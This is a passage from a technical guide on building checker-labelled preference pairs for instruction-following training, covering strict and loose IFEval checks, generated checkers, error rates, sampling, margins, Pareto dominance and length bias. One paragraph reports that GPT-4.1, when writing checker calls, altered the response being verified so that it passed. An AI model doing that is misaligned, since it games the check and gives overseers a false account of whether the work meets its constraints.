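### Strict and loose checking

IFEval's strict check runs each checker on the response exactly as the model wrote it. Its loose check also tries edited copies, because Zhou and colleagues found that strict checking fails some good responses. The possible edits are deleting Markdown asterisks, deleting the first line (often a phrase like "Sure, here it is:") and deleting the last line (often "Hope it helps."). All combinations of these edits, together with the unedited text, give eight versions $T_1(y), \dots, T_8(y)$. One pass among the eight is enough:

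$$v_i^{\text{loose}}(y) = \max_{t}\; v_i\big(T_t(y)\big)$$

In 2023 this raised per-prompt accuracy by 2.4 points for GPT-4 and 3.9 points for PaLM 2 S.

Deleting the first and last lines also removes a code fence, so the fenced bicycle response counts as valid JSON under the loose check. But this can hide a real failure. A 70-word description whose last line has 15 words passes "fewer than 60 words", a risk that Zhou and colleagues point out. A banned word in the first line also goes undetected.

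Another weakness is that each constraint can pass on a different one of the eight versions. Suppose a prompt asks for JSON and for at least 60 words, and the model writes a ten-word introduction followed by 55 words of JSON. The response passes the JSON check once the introduction is removed, but it needs the introduction to reach 60 words. Its loose hard score is 1, although no single version meets both constraints.

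Strict checking suits training labels better than loose checking. Training makes the chosen response more likely, and a loose check can allow a response that breaks its constraints to be chosen. A strict check can wrongly reject a response that follows its constraints, for example because the required closing phrase is in bold. That mistake probably does less harm, since the model mainly learns to leave out the bold.

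A developer can avoid most errors of both kinds by requiring chosen responses to pass the strict check and rejected ones to fail even the loose check, and leaving the rest out of the data. The exception is a response that passes only the loose check because of a habit the developer wants to train away, which should be used as a rejected response. For example, if the shop's software cannot read fenced JSON, fenced responses belong among the rejected ones.

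### Checkers written by a language model

A programmer can write 25 or 50 checkers by hand. With thousands of constraint types, a language model has to write them, and the developer needs a way to find the bad ones without reading them all. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play with Execution Feedback*, built a system called AutoIF for this:

1. People write a small set of seed instructions with one constraint each, and the model writes variations on them.
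2. For each instruction, the model writes several checkers and several test cases.
3. A script runs every checker on every test case. It keeps a checker only if the code runs and gets more than half of the test cases right. It keeps a test case only if more than half of the checkers get it right. An instruction needs at least one surviving checker and one surviving test case.
4. The model translates each surviving checker back into an instruction. A second model, trained to recognise whether one sentence contradicts another, compares it with the original, and the script drops contradictions.

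AutoIF then pairs the surviving instructions with real user questions. The model rates how well each instruction suits its question from 1 to 10, and pairs that score below 8 are dropped. When AutoIF builds preference pairs, a chosen response has to pass more than half of the checkers for its instruction, and a rejected one has to fail them all.

These filters are fairly weak. The same model writes the checkers and the tests, so a misreading that appears in both goes undetected. The last step removes a checker only if its back-translation contradicts the instruction. For example, if the instruction is "fewer than 60 words" but the checker also accepts exactly 60, the back-translation is "at most 60 words". Any response with fewer than 60 words also has at most 60, so the second model should find no contradiction, and the faulty checker stays.

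The filters seem to help a little. Dong, Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B on AutoIF data, then repeated the run with parts of the filtering switched off. With all filters on, loose per-prompt accuracy on IFEval was 46.6%. It fell by 0.8 points without back-translation, 1.6 points without the cross-check in step 3, and 2.2 points with no quality filter. With 541 test prompts, sampling error is about two points, so no single drop is strong evidence, but scores on a second benchmark, FollowBench, fell too. The choice of model mattered far more. When GPT-4 replaced Qwen2-72B as the writer, accuracy rose to 59.5%. GPT-4 also wrote the responses, so better checkers can explain only part of that gain.

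*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, which builds pairs by altering constraints, sets a higher bar. The model writes one checker per constraint and six test cases. The checker must get more than 80% of them right, which means at least five, or the model has to write it again. The paper compares the resulting verdicts with those of IFEval's official code on responses to 108 prompts:

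| Method | Good responses wrongly failed (of 81) | Bad responses wrongly passed (of 27) |
|---|---|---|
| One generated checker per constraint | 15 | 0 |
| One generated checker per prompt | 34 | 0 |
| Language model as judge | 29 | 4 |

Separate checkers for each constraint clearly beat a single function for the whole prompt, but they still failed almost one in five good responses. The zero false-pass rate in the last column is encouraging, but it is based on 27 responses, so the true rate could be as high as about 10%.

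Peng and colleagues generated Python checkers for length, format and keyword constraints, read the code by hand and found almost no errors. Their three categories are simpler than IFEval's full list, which may explain the better result. People reading code can also miss edge cases like the one that fails the long bicycle response.

A correct checker can still pass a bad response if a model changes the response before it is checked. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, tested generated checkers on 820 labelled responses, with a language model judging the constraints that code cannot check. Their system wrongly passed 23 responses, compared with 347 for a plain LLM judge. In all 23 cases, GPT-4.1 wrote a correct-looking call to the checker but changed the response while copying it into the call, and the changed text satisfied the instruction.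 A training pipeline should therefore pass the stored response directly to the checker rather than have a model copy it.

The model that writes the checkers also has to be capable enough. When Su and colleagues' system used the small GPT-4o-mini, it did worse than the same model acting as a plain judge. GPT-4o-mini often wrote code to check constraints that depended on meaning. For example, when asked to check that a text was about education, it wrote a search for the word "education".

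### The same constraint in different words

The same checker works for two prompts that ask for the same thing in different words, but a model may respond to them differently. Zhan and colleagues measured this with WISE, a test suite of 100 short factual tasks, each requiring an answer of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Thirteen models from seven providers answered each task three times under each wording, and the same checker scored every answer. The main results leave out two Gemini models, which gave very short answers whatever length the prompt required.

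| Wording | Answers with exactly N words |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

In a second run, replacing the plain wording with "Use no word count except N" lowered accuracy from 49.2% to 18.7%. Negative phrasing is only part of the cause, because "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N", which contains no negation, also lowered accuracy, from 54.9% to 36.7% with nine of the models.

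The effect extends beyond exact lengths. When six models had to use a keyword exactly once, accuracy dropped from 77.4% with a positive wording to 44.3% with an "avoid" wording. For a range of 8 to 12 words, the drop was smaller, from 89.4% to 80.6%. For JSON, the order reversed, and the "avoid" wording did best, at 20.6% against 13.1%.

The odd wordings are clear enough that the labels are mostly fair, and models that fail on them are failing to follow the instruction. Five annotators judged six of the wordings, and at least 90% of their judgements for each wording took it to require exactly N words. All five read "Your answer should have no length other than N words" that way every time, yet models scored 12.2 points lower on it than on the plain wording.

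A pass rate depends on both the constraint and its wording. If every training prompt uses the same template, a low pass rate may be due more to the template than to the constraint. Writing several wordings for each constraint type, and recording which one each prompt uses, would help the developer tell whether a constraint is hard or just awkwardly worded.

Rewording a prompt brings back the risk that it no longer matches its record. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, check for mismatches by showing a language model both the prompt and the source code of its checker. GPT-5-mini flagged 898 of 900 prompts in which they had deliberately put errors. They had refined its instructions on those same prompts, so it would probably catch a somewhat smaller share of errors in new data. They also tuned it to flag anything doubtful,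 so some good prompts are lost. This is acceptable for training data because the generator can always make more.

### How errors add up over k checkers

Because the hard score depends on all k checkers, small error rates grow with k. Let $a$ be the chance that a checker fails a response that satisfies its constraint, and $b$ the chance that it passes one that does not. If errors are independent, a response that breaks $m$ of its $k$ constraints gets a hard score of 1 with probability

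$$P(H = 1) = b^{m}\,(1-a)^{k-m}$$

For a perfect response, $m$ is 0 and the formula reduces to $(1-a)^k$:

| False fails per checker | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 96% | 94% |
| 2% | 98% | 92% | 89% |
| 5% | 95% | 81% | 74% |

The generated checkers from the cross-relational paper passed 66 of 81 good responses, or 81%. IFEval prompts have about 1.5 constraints on average, so each checker must have failed roughly 12% of the good responses it saw. With five constraints per prompt (k = 5), similar checkers would pass only about half of the responses that satisfy every constraint. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that checkers that seem tolerable on IFEval could ruin data with four to six constraints per prompt.

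False passes come mostly from responses that break only one constraint, because a response that breaks three gets a false pass only if three checkers err at once, which almost never happens. Suppose that k is 4, both error rates are 2%, and 10% of the sampled responses are perfect, 40% break exactly one constraint and the rest break more. Then about 8% of the responses with a hard score of 1 actually break a constraint, which is four times the error rate of a single checker. Dropping prompts where all or no samples pass does not remove these errors.

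Checker errors are rarely independent in practice. A single code fence can cause errors in both the JSON checker and the word counter, but this counts only once in the hard score, so the formula overestimates how often that score is wrong. A bigger problem is that a checker makes the same mistakes repeatedly, so they don't average out as the data set grows.

### A test routine

The first test for each checker is a list of short cases, written by hand, with known verdicts. The useful ones sit on either side of a choice. The cases below assume bare JSON with exactly two keys, word counts on the parsed values without splitting at hyphens, and whole-word searches:

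| Constraint | Should pass | Should fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 60 words | 59 words; 59 words, three of them hyphenated; 58 words plus the two keys | 60 words; 60 words with `\n` as the only break between two of them |
| Lower case | digits; `\u00E9` inside a value | one capital letter in the last word; a capital É |
| JSON with title and body | keys in reverse order; JSON spread over several lines | a code fence; a missing key; a third key; the same key twice; an empty body |
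| No "compact" | "compactly"; "impact" | "ultra-compact"; "compact" straight after `\n` |

The raw-text checkers at the start of this section get several of these cases wrong. The list is meant to catch such errors, and it should be rerun after every change to the code.

The next step is to write a complete, good answer to each of a few prompts of every kind and run all k checkers on it. This catches errors that testing each checker alone cannot, such as the mismatched separators in the sample prompt from Kim and colleagues. Wrongly failed answers deserve most of the attention because they seem to be more common than wrongly passed ones. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) lists 28 defects in the checkers of a benchmark for coding agents, of which 24 failed correct work and two passed incorrect work. The benchmark's developers had first blamed the model in 27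 of the 28 cases.

Mathematics checkers also tend to reject correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, mostly with differences in language, formatting or notation. A pass rate near zero for any constraint type should therefore count as a suspected bug until a hand-written answer passes.

The last test uses real responses from the model, since people rarely think of everything a model might write. Someone labels a sample by hand without seeing the checker's results, then compares the two. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) describes such an audit, which found a checker that counted the opening line of a code fence as a short title. After a fix, 18 of the 19 audited checkers agreed with every hand label, and the other wrongly failed 3 of 15 responses.

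Each checker in that audit had only 15 to 31 labels, so a checker that agreed with all of them could still have an error rate of 10% or more. Ruling out a rate above 2% with 95% confidence takes about 150 labelled responses per checker, with no disagreements. Labelling that many responses for a few dozen constraint types takes a day or two, and it makes sense to begin with the types that appear in the most prompts.

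## Sampling responses and choosing a passing and a failing one

Once the checkers are reliable, a developer can have a model answer each prompt several times and look for two answers with different scores. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Sample N responses to the prompt independently. The temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, has to be high enough for the responses to differ. Kim and colleagues use 1.0, and Dong and colleagues use 0.8 in AutoIF.
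2. Run all k checkers on every response and store each verdict, not just the total.
3. Set two numbers, c and r, with c greater than r. Pair a response that satisfies exactly c constraints (the chosen one) with a response that satisfies exactly r (the rejected one).
4. Remove both responses from the pool before forming the next pair, so that no response appears twice.

Wang and colleagues sample four responses to each prompt. The chosen response must satisfy every constraint, and the rejected one must fail at least one. Small models often fail all four times, so they add one of the model's wrong responses to the prompt as an example, to make a correct response more likely. Anyone who uses this method should store the pair with the original prompt, since users won't supply a wrong answer for the model to improve on.

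### Eight responses to the bicycle prompt

Suppose a model answers the bicycle prompt eight times:

| Response | JSON with two keys | Fewer than 60 words | Lower case | No "compact" | Soft score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass (38) | pass | pass | 4/4 |
| B | pass | pass (57) | pass | pass | 4/4 |
| C | pass | pass (44) | pass | fail | 3/4 |
| D | pass | fail (83) | pass | pass | 3/4 |
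| E | fail | pass (52) | pass | pass | 3/4 |
| F | pass | fail (91) | pass | fail | 2/4 |
| G | fail | fail (72) | pass | pass | 2/4 |
| H | fail | fail (104) | fail | pass | 1/4 |

E, G and H fail the JSON check because they add a third key, "price", so the other checkers can still read their text.

With c = 4 and r = 3, A or B can be paired with C, D or E, which gives six possible pairs, but only two if no response appears twice. With c = 4 and r = 1, the same restriction leaves only one pair, because H is the only response that satisfies exactly one constraint.

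Suppose m of the N sampled responses pass every constraint. If any failing response can be the rejected one, there are m(N − m) possible pairs, but at most min(m, N − m) if each response is used only once. For the bicycle prompt, 2 of the 8 responses pass, which gives 12 possible pairs, or 2 without reuse. If all or none of the responses pass, both formulas give zero, and the prompt yields no pairs.

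Pairing every passing response with every failing one requires no extra sampling, but it overuses some responses and prompts. If one response out of 64 passes, it would be the chosen response in 63 pairs, and the model would train on the same text 63 times. A prompt with 32 passes would contribute 1,024 pairs and dominate the data. Even if each response is used only once, the prompt with 32 passes gives 32 pairs and the prompt with one pass gives one, so a cap of a few pairs per prompt is sensible.

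Extra pairs from the same prompts also seem to add little. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tested this on UltraFeedback, a public preference data set with four responses per prompt. Pairing the same responses in more combinations increased the data from 64,000 pairs to 383,000, but the average benchmark score hardly changed, and the scores on three benchmarks fell slightly. Adding new prompts did help.

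### The model's own samples or a pool of models

The responses can come from the model to be trained (on-policy) or from other models (off-policy). A pool of models gives more variety, and a strong one may pass prompts that the model to be trained always fails. On-policy samples are useful because they contain mistakes the model actually makes, and making a rejected response less likely achieves little if the model would never have written it.

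Lambert and colleagues compared off-policy data, on-policy data and a mixture of the two on one set of prompts. In the off-policy data, both responses in a pair came from models other than the one to be trained. In the data they call strictly on-policy, one response came from the model to be trained and the other from a different model. Including on-policy responses raised the average score across their benchmarks.

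This result is only indirect evidence for pairs labelled by checkers. GPT-4o labelled the pairs by rating each response for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness, and the benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety as well as instruction following. A model judge like this often chooses a response that breaks the prompt's constraints. When the team ran checkers on the chosen responses in a set of more than 66,000 pairs with IFEval constraints, only about 26,000 passed. The experiment also did not test pairs in which both responses came from the model being trained, which is the usual arrangement with checkers.

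AutoIF provides a closer test, since code labels the pairs from both sources. Dong and colleagues trained small models either on responses from a larger supervising model or on the small model's own samples. The table gives loose per-prompt accuracy on IFEval:

| Trained model | Supervising model | Supervisor's responses | Own samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-72B | 44.7% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | GPT-4 | 59.3% | 59.5% |
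| Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | 41.6% | 43.1% |

The model's own samples did better in all three comparisons, but each gap is within the sampling error of about two points. The runs that used them also repeated the cycle of sampling and training, so the source of the responses was not the only difference. The model's own samples are still a sensible default because they performed at least as well and don't require a second model.

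When responses come from a pool of models, a strong model may supply most of the chosen responses and a weak one most of the rejected ones. The trained model can then reduce the loss by copying the strong model's style without getting better at following the constraints. A developer can avoid this by taking both responses in each pair from the same model.

### Pairs that share a beginning

Two independent samples usually differ from the first sentence onward, and most of the differences are unrelated to the constraints. If the responses shared their first half, the label would have to depend on the second half. Kim and colleagues tested whether pairs with a shared first half train a model better.

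They produced them with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs. Each node of the tree is a partial response $s$, and each branch is a continuation $a$, a short run of tokens. The search repeats three steps:

1. **Selection.** From the current node, move to the continuation with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + P(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{n(s)}}{1 + n(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average score found below that branch so far, $P$ measures how likely the continuation is under the model, and $n$ counts visits. The second term favours branches that the search has rarely tried.

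2. **Expansion.** Write four new continuations and complete each one four times. The score of a continuation is 0.8 times the average soft score of its completions plus 0.2 times a self-evaluation, in which the model judges whether the partial response fits the requested topic and tone.

3. **Backpropagation.** Update the averages and visit counts on the path back to the root.

Two continuations of the same node form a pair of responses with the same beginning. Kim and colleagues label these pairs using only the checkers' scores, so the labels mean the same thing as they do for independently sampled responses.

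The shared text has no direct effect on the DPO loss. If both responses begin with $s$ and continue with $u_w$ and $u_l$, the log-ratio of $s$ is the same in both and cancels:

$$d(y_w) - d(y_l) = d(u_w \mid s) - d(u_l \mid s)$$

With length-normalised DPO the two copies cancel only if the responses have the same length, because the loss divides them by different token counts.

For the comparison, Kim and colleagues sampled 64 independent responses per prompt and also ran the tree search. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO for one pass over each data set, keeping the number of pairs and the number of distinct prompts the same across data sets. They then sampled 16 responses to each test prompt and averaged the hard scores. Before DPO, the model scored 71.71 on IFEval.

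They ran 24 such comparisons, with k from 4 to 6 and various values of c and r. Tree search had the higher IFEval score in 19 of them, but the average gain was only about half a point. It was most useful when the chosen response satisfied just one constraint more than the rejected one. The table shows all four settings of this kind at k = 4 and k = 5, with scores on IFEval and on the team's harder test with four constraints per prompt:

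| k, c, r | IFEval, independent | IFEval, shared beginning | Harder test, independent | Harder test, shared beginning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2 | 77.52 | 77.89 | 36.20 | 38.89 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 76.74 | 79.59 | 35.02 | 39.05 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 75.64 | 77.40 | 32.98 | 37.63 |
| 5, 5, 4 | 74.18 | 75.15 | 33.38 | 34.88 |

This pattern makes sense because two independent responses differ in hundreds of irrelevant ways, and a shared beginning removes some of these differences. That helps more when only one constraint separates the responses than when three do, because a single relevant difference is harder to learn among so many irrelevant ones.

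Most of the other gaps are too small to rely on. Kim and colleagues report no repeated runs, and nominally identical settings score differently across their experiments. Independent sampling with k = 4, c = 3 and r = 0 scores 79.04, 79.70 and 80.06 on IFEval. With k = 5, c = 4 and r = 1, it scores 76.56, 78.95 and 79.51. Each experiment used a fixed amount of data, but the amount probably differed between experiments, which may explain the larger spread. A gap of less than about one point is therefore weak evidence, even within one experiment, unless it recurs across many settings.

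Kim and colleagues themselves doubt that the gain justifies the extra complexity in ordinary use. For most projects, it is simpler to sample responses independently and choose a pair with a larger score gap.

### How far apart the two scores should be

The margin is c − r, the number of constraints that the chosen response satisfies minus the number that the rejected one satisfies. Kim and colleagues varied it while keeping the number of pairs and distinct prompts fixed for each sampling method and value of k. These are the IFEval scores:

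| k, c | Sampling | Margin 3 | Margin 2 | Margin 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3 | independent | 79.04 | 78.66 | 74.60 |
| 4, 4 | independent | 79.24 | 77.44 | 74.09 |
| 5, 4 | independent | 76.56 | 74.57 | 72.80 |
| 5, 5 | independent | 76.32 | 74.13 | 72.40 |
| 4, 3 | tree search | 78.30 | 77.58 | 75.05 |
| 4, 4 | tree search | 79.48 | 77.76 | 75.65 |
| 5, 4 | tree search | 76.71 | 75.23 | 74.23 |
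| 5, 5 | tree search | 76.59 | 76.14 | 74.06 |

In every row, the score falls as the margin shrinks. Some single steps, such as the one from 79.04 to 78.66, could be noise, but all 16 steps are decreases. From margin 3 to margin 1, the score drops by 2.5 to 5.2 points, which is large compared with the gain of five to eight points over the untrained model in the best settings.

One likely reason is that in a pair with a margin of 3, the chosen response meets at least three constraints that the rejected one misses, while in a pair with a margin of 1 it may meet only one. Checker errors probably contribute too. If each of four checkers wrongly fails 2% of good responses, and the errors are independent, about 7.5% of perfect responses appear to satisfy only three constraints. When one of these is paired with a perfect response that passes all four checks, the model trains on a difference that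 doesn't exist. A false margin of 2 is much rarer, because only about 0.2% of perfect responses would appear to satisfy just two constraints.

The absolute scores matter much less than the margin. With k = 4, pairing chosen responses that satisfy three constraints with rejected ones that satisfy none gives 79.04, while pairing responses that satisfy all four with ones that satisfy one gives 79.24. The two settings at k = 5 are equally close. So the chosen response doesn't have to satisfy every constraint, at least when the constraints in the test differ from those in training. This is useful for difficult prompts, where a response that satisfies all four constraints may never appear but one that satisfies three often does.

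Insisting on a margin of 3 would throw away many usable pairs, so Kim and colleagues also tried mixtures. They kept the data set the same size and replaced some of the rejected responses with better ones, using tree search and c = 4:

| Values of r in the mixture | IFEval, k = 4 | IFEval, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 78.49 | 78.88 |
| 1 and 2 | 79.77 | 78.50 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 79.97 | 78.47 |

The mixtures gain up to 1.5 points at k = 4 and lose 0.4 at k = 5. Neither result is reliable, especially because the k = 4 baseline scored 78.49 here and 79.48 in a different experiment. But mixing doesn't appear to hurt much, so a developer can take the widest margin available for each prompt and keep pairs with narrower margins where there is nothing better. For the bicycle prompt, that would mean pairing one of the perfect responses with H and the other with F or G.

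### How many responses to sample

A larger N makes a wide margin easier to find, but sampling usually takes more compute than any other step in building the data. Kim and colleagues repeated their independent sampling at N = 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, with k = 5, c = 4 and r = 1 or 2. Scores rose steadily until about N = 32, then levelled off or fell.

Simple probability would produce a similar curve. Suppose one response in 20 has the score a pair needs. The chance of finding at least one in N samples is 1 − 0.95^N, which is 19% for N = 4, 56% for N = 16, 81% for N = 32 and 96% for N = 64. Each doubling eventually adds less. Part of the improvement may come from having more prompts with a usable pair.

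For 48,000 prompts, sampling N = 64 responses per prompt produces about 3.1 million responses, and N = 32 produces half that. It takes less compute to sample eight responses to every prompt, then sample more only for prompts without a good pair. This changes which prompts end up in the data, because hard prompts get more chances than easy ones, so the developer should record how many samples each prompt received.

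### When the checkers disagree about which response is better

With soft scores, the higher-scoring response can violate a constraint that the other response satisfies. In the bicycle example, C satisfies three constraints and H only one, so c = 3 and r = 1 would make C the chosen response. But C contains the banned word "compact", and H does not. Training on this pair would teach the model to use valid JSON, fewer words and lower case, but also to prefer the response with the banned word.

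A stricter rule avoids this. One response *Pareto-dominates* another if it passes every check that the other passes and at least one more. With $v_i(y)$ as the verdict of checker $i$,

$$y \succ_P y' \iff v_i(y) \ge v_i(y') \text{ for every } i, \text{ and } v_i(y) > v_i(y') \text{ for some } i$$

Under Pareto dominance, two responses are incomparable and do not form a pair if each passes a check that the other fails. Soft scores rank 23 of the 28 possible pairs of bicycle responses. Pareto dominance keeps 19 of these and drops C–G, C–H, E–F and F–H. A response that passes every check dominates every response that doesn't, so conflicts arise only when the chosen response fails a check.

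Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, tested this rule. Their baseline, DPO-Pareto, averages the ordinary DPO loss over all the dominance pairs for a prompt. Their own method, POLPO, treats the comparisons as parts of one ranking. Each response has a score $s_i = \beta\, d(y_i)$, the same quantity that DPO uses, and the probability of a complete ranking $\sigma$ from best to worst is

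$$p(\sigma) = \prod_{j=1}^{N-1} \frac{e^{s_{\sigma_j}}}{\sum_{l=j}^{N} e^{s_{\sigma_l}}}$$

At each place in the ranking, the formula picks one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to $e^{s}$. POLPO adds up the probabilities of all rankings that agree with the dominance pairs and trains the model to maximize the total.

Among just the bicycle responses C, E and G, E dominates G, and C is incomparable with both. Three rankings place E above G: E–G–C, E–C–G and C–E–G. Their probabilities add up to $e^{s_E}/(e^{s_E}+e^{s_G})$, which doesn't depend on C's score and equals the DPO probability for the pair E–G. The two methods generally differ when a prompt has several dominance pairs, because POLPO uses the probability that all of them hold at once, while DPO-Pareto treats each pair separately.

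Yamashita and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two instruction-following data sets, with 16 fresh responses per prompt at every step. IFM5 is the set that Pyatkin and colleagues released for training, with up to five constraints per prompt, and MulDimIF has four levels of difficulty. They also trained a smaller model for MathIF, which adds one to three constraints to mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which the response satisfied every constraint:

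| Method | IFM5 | MulDimIF | MathIF, constraints only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 27.1 | 57.3 | 25.2 |
| GRPO with hard scores | 56.4 | 88.3 | 41.9 |
| GRPO with soft scores | 57.1 | 89.1 | 70.5 |
| DPO-Pareto | 61.0 | 89.0 | 72.6 |
| POLPO | 61.3 | 90.1 | 78.1 |

On IFM5, POLPO and DPO-Pareto are effectively tied, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6 over three runs. The 1.1-point gap on MulDimIF is not much larger than the variation between runs. POLPO's lead on MathIF is bigger, but it shrinks to 33.8% against 31.9%, or eight problems out of 420, when the mathematical answer must also be right. Ordinary DPO on Pareto pairs therefore gets most of the benefit without a new loss function.

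These experiments don't show that Pareto pairs are better than pairs chosen by soft score, because no instruction-following run used DPO or POLPO with soft-score comparisons. Yamashita and colleagues tested both kinds of comparison with POLPO's loss on a set of short Python problems. The larger model solved 67.9% with Pareto comparisons and 67.4% with comparisons by the number of tests passed. The smaller model solved 44.7% and 42.0%, respectively, with a standard deviation of 1.9 on the 42.0%.

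The margin experiments also suggest that conflicts, where the chosen response breaks a constraint that the rejected one satisfies, do limited damage. With k = 4, c = 3 and r = 2, the chosen response breaks one constraint and the rejected one breaks two. If these mistakes were random, half of all pairs would contain a conflict. The true share is probably lower, since both responses tend to miss the hardest constraint. With c = 4 and r = 3, no pair can contain a conflict. Yet in Kim and colleagues' experiments with independent samples, the IFEval scores were 74.60 for the first setting and 74.09 for the second.

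The Pareto rule is still worth applying because it removes the contradictory pairs while losing hardly any prompts. Before training, 47.7% of the IFM5 prompts had at least one dominance pair among their 16 responses, and the same percentage had responses with different soft scores. Only 17.7% had both a perfect response and an imperfect one, so accepting imperfect chosen responses makes far more prompts usable.

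### Length and other unwanted differences

DPO trains on every difference between the chosen and rejected responses, most obviously length, and not just on whether they pass the checkers. Under "use fewer than 60 words", the chosen response is usually the shorter one. In the bicycle example, the passing responses average 47.5 words and the failing ones about 74, and the passing response is shorter in 10 of the 12 possible pairs.

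The model can then reduce its loss by writing less on every prompt, whatever the limit is. A pair of responses with 38 and 104 words does little to prevent this, because it fits any limit from "fewer than 39" to "fewer than 104". A pair with 57 and 72 words fits only limits from "fewer than 58" to "fewer than 72", so it gives the model much more information about the number in the prompt.

The passing and failing responses can also differ in length even when the prompt sets no length limit. Each extra sentence adds a chance of using a banned word or a capital letter. If each sentence has a 5% chance of breaking such a rule, a response with four sentences passes 81% of the time and one with 12 sentences passes 54% of the time. Longer responses are more likely to pass constraints that require keywords or a minimum number of something.

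A simple way to detect the problem before training is to guess that the shorter response in each pair is the chosen one and measure how often this is right. A result near 50% means that length doesn't help predict the chosen response. For the bicycle combinations, the guess is right 83% of the time. The developer should run this test separately for each constraint type, because types that favour short responses can cancel out those that favour long ones in the total.

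After training, the developer can give the model the same base prompt with limits of 30, 60, 120 and 240 words and with no limit, then compare the answer lengths with those from before training. If the model has learned the rule, its answer lengths will change with the limit, and answers without a limit will stay about as long as before. If it has only learned to be brief, all its answers will get shorter. High accuracy on "fewer than N words" doesn't show which it has learned, since a very short answer passes almost any such test.

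There are several ways to balance the data:

- For constraints unrelated to length, pair responses of similar length. B with C and A with E give chosen responses that average 47.5 words and rejected ones that average 48. These pairs teach the banned word and the JSON keys without favouring short text.
- For length limits, prefer pairs that lie just on either side of the limit, such as B with G. Leave out responses so close to it that the verdict depends on how the checker counts hyphenated words.
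- Include as many "at least N words" prompts as "fewer than N words" prompts, with N drawn from the same range. The chosen response will then be the longer one about as often as the shorter one.

Matching lengths restricts the choice of pairs. The bicycle response with the widest margin, H, is also the longest, so a developer who wants both a wide margin and similar lengths may have to sample more responses. Kim and colleagues don't report response lengths, so it is unclear how much of their margin effect comes from length.

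Length-normalised DPO doesn't remove the link between a response's length and its label. If the chosen responses are consistently shorter than the rejected ones, the model can still lower the normalised loss by writing shorter responses.

The evidence for the normalised loss is also fairly weak. Lambert and colleagues compared training methods on UltraFeedback, starting from a model with an average benchmark score of 55.7. Normalised DPO scored between 46.8 and 57.3 across the six settings they list, while plain DPO scored 55.2 with the only setting listed. UltraFeedback's preference labels also don't come from checkers.

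The chosen responses may also differ from the rejected ones in other accidental ways, such as opening with a greeting more often, using a particular layout or coming more often from one model in a pool. To check for such patterns, a developer can train a small text classifier to pick the chosen response without seeing the prompt. If it does much better than chance, the words it relies on show what separates the two groups. Some of these differences will be legitimate, such as the braces in JSON, and the rest need balancing. The classifier won't detect that a chosen response is a worse description of the bicycle, so someone also has to read a sample of the pairs for content.

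## Building pairs by changing the constraints

Sampling gives no pair when every response to a prompt gets the same score. But whether a response passes also depends on the constraints in the prompt. An 83-word description of a bicycle fails "fewer than 60 words" and passes "fewer than 90 words". A developer can therefore edit the constraints until one response satisfies them and another doesn't.

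### Answering a weaker prompt

The simplest edit is to relax or drop a constraint, have a model answer the weaker prompt, and use that answer as the rejected response to the original prompt. Suppose the bicycle prompt loses its last constraint:

> Describe a folding bicycle for a shop website. Answer in valid JSON with the keys title and body, use fewer than 60 words, and use only lower-case letters.

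A model that reads this version may well write "a compact bicycle for trains and small flats". That answer breaks the original prompt's ban on "compact", so it can be paired with an answer that avoids the word. Relaxing the word limit from 60 to 120 would work the same way.

Lambert and colleagues used relaxed constraints to build Persona IF, a set of 19,890 pairs for Tülu 3. They included it in the training mix for their 8-billion-parameter model but not for the 70-billion-parameter one. Its effect is unclear. In one comparison, adding Persona IF to an otherwise identical mix lowered the average benchmark score from 62.27 to 61.99, but changing only the random seed in the preceding stage of training moved the smaller model's average by as much. The average also covers many other skills, so instruction following could have improved even though the average did not.

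In *MuSC* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the model splits a prompt into its constraints, deletes a random fraction of them, and combines the rest into a new prompt. It then answers both prompts. The answer to the full prompt becomes the chosen response, and the answer to the shortened prompt becomes the rejected one. The method needs no stronger model.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs built from 2,000 existing prompts and tested it on CFBench, where GPT-4o judges the responses. With ordinary DPO, the share of prompts on which the model satisfied every constraint rose from 24% to 30%. Having the model sample several responses and grade them itself in detail raised it to 29%. With prompts the model wrote, both methods reached 28%. Dropping constraints did about as well as sampling responses and having a model judge them, but in this experiment they didn't compare it with sampling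 responses and checking them with code.

These steps don't test either answer, so the chosen one can violate the prompt. In the paper's own example, the prompt asks for a four-line poem about a night scene, with five words per line and no reference to the moon or stars. The chosen poem refers to the moon in its first line, "Moonlight glows on still lakes".

The rejected response can be mislabeled too. If half of all bicycle descriptions omit "compact" even without the ban, a rejected response generated without the ban will obey the original prompt about half the time. When the constraints are checkable, the developer can fix this with almost no compute by running the original prompt's checkers on both responses and keeping the pair only if the chosen one passes them all and the rejected one fails at least one.

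The other weakness, which checkers can't fix, is that the rejected response was written for a different prompt. A model told to use lower case may never write capitals. If the rejected response contains capitals because that constraint was dropped, the pair penalises a mistake the model doesn't make.

### Adding a limit to an existing pair

A developer can also start from a pair that already has a label and add a constraint that may change it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) does this with length limits. Suppose a judge has compared two answers to "Describe a folding bicycle for a shop website" and preferred a 120-word description to a 45-word one:

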